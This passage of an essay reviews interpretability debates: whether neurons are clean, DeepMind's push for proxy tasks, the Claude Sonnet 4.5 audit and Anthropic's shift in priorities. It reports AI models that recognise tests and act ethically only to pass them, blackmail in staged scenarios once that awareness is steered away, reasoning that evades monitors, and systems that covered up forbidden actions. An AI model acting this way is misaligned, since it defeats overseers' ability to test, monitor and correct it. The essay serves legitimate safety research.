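Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind about the circuit in October 2026. Nobody disputes that the weights exist. But if the network had stored the car in this combination, something later in the network should read it back out, and he writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing does. He now considers the circuit an ordinary case of generalizing and combining features. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one.

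This is a good test because the later weights should look different under the two readings. A negative result is harder to establish than a positive one, since several later neurons might each use the combination weakly. Whatever the result, one example is weak evidence for a general theory. A striking pattern can be real even if it was cherry-picked, but researchers can't conclude from it that the pattern is common.

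Cammarata's other evidence concerns neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now attributes this to their shared V shape, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had once understood almost none there. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

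He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron gradually comes to detect more things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would call these inputs unrelated.

The retraining shows that superposition is not inevitable in a network of this size, but not what the original network was doing, because the new one has a different design. Cammarata also retrained the original design and reports that its messiest neurons were spreading into neighboring concepts. However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found curve detectors at orientations for which the early layers had no single neuron, and split some mixed neurons into cleaner features. That looks like information stored in combinations of neurons. But two neurons for neighboring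 orientations will both respond to a curve between them, so an SAE could find an in-between detector even if the network never uses it as a separate unit.

Mixed neurons also don't prove superposition. Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) gives three other ways they can arise. The simplest involves two neurons and two features. If one feature activates the neurons as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the network has no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere with each other.

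### Neurons in language models

Cammarata extends his argument to language models, estimating from preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and he warns that the figure depends on what one counts as a single thing. In the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

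*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and a judge model could use the description to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

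The last result is the most convincing, because a description that only summarized old examples would be unlikely to produce record activations on new text. The 95% is less impressive, since random text is usually about something else. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really have several unrelated roles. These measurements are not direct evidence about the car-and-dog circuit, which is in a different kind of network.

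Their sparsity figure also came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons for every word, the share kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, still far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The number kept rose about twentyfold. A researcher who wants to explain one prediction of the largest model therefore has many more neurons to examine, even if each is clean, which the study did not measure.

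The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post on Goodfire's two pieces, asks whether the results would hold for gibberish, for patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and for prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary web text might behave differently in the cases that matter for safety.

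Some independent evidence favors Cammarata's view of neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

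Even if neurons are mostly clean, superposition may exist elsewhere in a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. She argues that the need for compression is greater there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, so those tools could still be needed even if neurons are clean.

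## DeepMind's demand for objective tasks, and the replies

The dispute over neurons and SAEs is hard to settle partly because interpretability researchers disagree about what would count as success. On 1 December 2025, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). They announced that their team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, and urged other researchers to judge their own work by objective tasks.

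The DeepMind researchers never mention Olah and Jermyn's essay, but their post takes a different position on the same problem of how researchers can avoid fooling themselves when nobody knows the right answer.

### What DeepMind asks for

The DeepMind team's main priority is for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most tasks) to go well. Nanda and colleagues want each project to have a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help with this. They also want each project to have a proxy task, an objective task on today's models where success should indicate progress toward the North Star. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them, and the proxy task would be to find a current model that does this and suppress the behavior. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at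 it would change the researchers' minds about how much progress they have made.

Researchers may also start from curiosity, but they should pick a setting where useful phenomena are likely to turn up, such as real deception by a deployed model, and decide beforehand how long to explore. DeepMind aims for two weeks, though Nanda and colleagues say the ideal length varies. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task that validates what they found. If they can't find one, they should move on, or at most allow themselves one more fixed period.

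DeepMind argues that validation should not rest purely on interpretability concepts. In its example, a researcher reports that an SAE feature has a causal effect and that its examples suggest the model knows it is being tested. Better evidence would come from building a steering vector (a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity) from prompts about testing and showing that it makes the model blackmail people more often, since anyone can recognize blackmail in the output. The researcher's claim relies on the SAE and on someone's reading of the examples, and the experiments with random SAEs showed how convincing such examples can look.

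Orgad, Barez and colleagues make a similar demand in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want to judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. This seems stricter than DeepMind's rule, which a correct prediction about a model can satisfy even if nobody acts on it.

### Proxy tasks and proxy metrics

Proxy tasks are further removed from the tool under test than the proxy metrics that Olah and Jermyn criticize. A proxy metric such as reconstruction error describes the SAE, and researchers have to assume that it is related to understanding. As an example of a proxy task, Nanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers try to find it. As in Wood's test of N-rays, someone knows the answer, but the people being tested do not.

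Objective tasks can still mislead. Some of the researchers looking for the hidden goal could search the model's training data, which contained a few obviously suspicious documents, so Nanda and colleagues concede that some solutions amounted to a fancy text search. They also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. Olah and Jermyn ask whether anyone has shown that metrics track the property of interest, and that question therefore applies to tasks as well.

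### DeepMind's year with sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for a way to turn any internal activity into something readable. They measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and they now consider this a significant mistake. They showed that SAEs still worked on very large models, and they found designs with better scores. But they did not know what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low the error had to be for any particular purpose. Nanda admitted this at the time, writing in a 2024 reply to Bushnaq that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

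Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more from tasks. They had predicted that a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better if it used a few readable SAE features, but it mostly did not. One outside study found that SAEs helped to detect personal information, but they were outperformed on English-only data. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that respond to people and places the model has learned facts about.

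The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. The team made SAEs a lower priority because the results did not justify so much of the field's effort.

Olah and Jermyn would agree that the metric was a poor guide, and the tanh SAEs and SAEBench support that view. But their remedy, reading the features, would probably not have led to DeepMind's conclusion. A feature can look clean and still be a worse detector than an ordinary probe, which only a comparison on the same data will reveal. Poor detection results, however, are weak evidence that the features aren't real. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons in a similar way. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well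 than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This result is useful for building a detector, but it doesn't refute the claim that neurons are easy to interpret.

### How much the two positions differ

DeepMind's standard allows more qualitative work than its emphasis on tasks suggests. Nanda and colleagues list "qualitative insight" among the strengths of interpretability researchers, by which they mean finding the main factors behind particular instances of a model's behavior. They also accept a very simple kind of proxy task, in which a researcher uses a hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention and then tries the intervention.

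One of their examples began with a comparison between a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before answering, and the base model it came from. For each next word, the researchers computed the KL divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the two models give to word w. D is zero where the models agree. It turned out to be small almost everywhere, with the main peaks at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back on an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could carry on fairly well by itself. They guessed that it already knew how to backtrack but not when. To test this, they let the base model do the writing and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

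Olah and Jermyn recommend a similar order, with inspection before measurement. The two positions differ most when researchers can't find an objective task. Hooke, for example, could not have named one for the cells he saw. Olah and Jermyn would keep a striking observation and return to it, while DeepMind would drop the project.

But DeepMind uses its rule to judge two separate questions, whether an observation is true and whether it is worth more of someone's time. Nanda and colleagues write that validation shows that insights "are real and matter". If researchers cannot find a task within two weeks, that is some evidence that a finding does not matter for DeepMind's purposes, but much weaker evidence that it is false. The time limit is easier to defend as a rule for allocating effort, and Nanda and colleagues allow researchers to treat it as a point to check in and decide whether to continue.

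### The Sonnet 4.5 audit

Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, which put a model in staged situations and count how often it misbehaves. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misbehavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because Sonnet had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass.

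A team led by Jack Lindsey then steered Sonnet away from this awareness by subtracting a vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. For example, suppose two neurons have activity (4, 1) on a prompt that suggests a test and (1, 1) on a similar prompt that suggests real use. The vector is the difference, (3, 0). If the activity during a later test is (5, 2), subtracting the vector gives (2, 2). When the team subtracted the real vector, Sonnet misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

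Olah and Jermyn could cite the 0% as an example of a misleading summary. More test runs would have narrowed the error bar without correcting the answer. For DeepMind, the case shows the value of trying simple methods on a real problem. Nanda and colleagues would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one, but SAEs did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the post appeared, Nanda said that the old ambition of near-complete understanding had been useless here.

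Neither side can treat 8% as Sonnet's true rate of misalignment. The steering only partly removed Sonnet's awareness of being tested, and DeepMind considers today's alignment tests highly contrived. Nanda and colleagues also mention that the vector may contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior instead of uncovering it, though they doubt this explains the result. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same strength would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but it would not rule out that concepts in this particular vector caused the behavior. A better test would subtract the same vector in situations that Sonnet already believes are real. If the steering works only by removing suspicion, it should change little there.

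### Lindsey's practice and the *Biology* paper

Lindsey's team began the audit without a proxy task. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more. Several vectors completely stopped Sonnet from saying that it suspected a test but did not lead to blackmail, so a team that had optimized for stopping those statements could have quit too early. Optimizing for blackmail would have been worse, because the team wanted to measure the misalignment rate.

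Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. In another project, his collaborators spent a month or two on the vague question of what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, really is. They eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to it, and only then arrived at a concrete test, which was whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to manipulate without reducing its abilities. Nanda and colleagues say the project might have gone nowhere if the team had looked for tasks from the start. They attribute the success of Lindsey's five-person team to good taste and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find, and doubt that most readers can work with the same freedom.

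Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had already combined free exploration with later tests in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a collection of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders to graph the features that seemed to lead to each answer, then checked the graph by changing those features in the model itself. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The result passes DeepMind's test because anyone can see that the answer changed as predicted.

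The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were mostly successes. The Dallas example is therefore good evidence that the model sometimes reasons in two steps, but it can't show how often. That fraction is rough, because the researchers judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying".

### Curiosity and its track record

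Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the most prominent objection in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks asking about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. David Bau, who leads an interpretability group at Northeastern University, wrote a separate response called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

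Nanda and colleagues grant that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and say their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they argue, from an impression of the field and not a count, that curiosity-driven work is already too common, because many researchers enjoy it most. Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work.

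Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, as Olah and Jermyn's historical discoveries were. They are also better evidence against setting a deadline than against requiring validation. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 23 years after returning from his voyage, so he would have failed almost any time limit. But people could check the predictions of Newton's mechanics about planets and tides without accepting his concepts.

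### Whether the tasks stay useful

Another commenter worried that tasks on current models will favor methods that later stop working. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. The commenter expected this trick to fail as models learn to recognize it, and preferred to test methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a certain property, in this case awareness of the trick. DeepMind's side replied that researchers can use such a model to test a narrow prediction, but that exploring it freely may reveal only quirks of how it was built.

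*the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different worry, that judging research by tasks will select the wrong projects. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, yet the results have to compete with those of simpler methods. Projects will then survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not they explain anything. The author's example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An NLA uses two copies of a language model. One describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The author objects that nobody can trace which part of the state led to a description, and that the first copy may make things up.

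Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they relied on other evidence. The descriptions became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the context implied it. The researchers also used independent methods to check case studies from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In an automated test, AI agents tried to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) did better than the baselines. This result is good evidence that NLAs help investigators, but it doesn't show that any one description is true, because an investigator can benefit from a tool that is often wrong by checking its suggestions.

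### Thresholds and causes

DeepMind asks researchers to set the time limit in advance, but lets them choose the task after they have seen their results. This makes it easier to find a task that fits by luck. If a worthless finding has a 5% chance of appearing to pass any one task, and the researchers try 20 independent tasks, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

They can avoid this by exploring freely and then, before a final run on new prompts, writing down which behavior should change, by how much, and what result would count against them. Mahale fixed his plan in advance when he compared analyses of GPT-2. Nanda and colleagues describe the blackmail result as something researchers recognize when they see it. That may be enough for a jump from 0% to 8%, but a jump from 0% to 1% would need a threshold.

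Causal evidence has limits too. Lin and Liu point out that an intervention can change behavior for reasons other than the proposed mechanism, and this applies to steering on DeepMind's tasks as much as to any other experiment. Nanda and colleagues discuss this problem in their work on features for familiar names. Steering with these features made models invent facts about unfamiliar things or answer "I don't know" to easy questions, but many vectors could disrupt a model's answers like this. Nanda and colleagues found the result convincing because they had found the features without reference to refusing or answering, which made the effect less likely to be built in. They therefore counted how the features were found as evidence, alongside the size of the effect.

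### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved toward DeepMind's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and translating internal activity into text has gone better.

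One reason for the change is that developers may soon be unable to rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

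Investigating an incident and monitoring conversations require different evidence. An investigation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey puts it. An average over thousands of other conversations can't show this, so investigators have to examine the case closely and check their reading by other methods. Evaluating a monitor requires measured error rates. Suppose 10 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. It will raise about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them will be real. A handful of well-chosen examples would not reveal this. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
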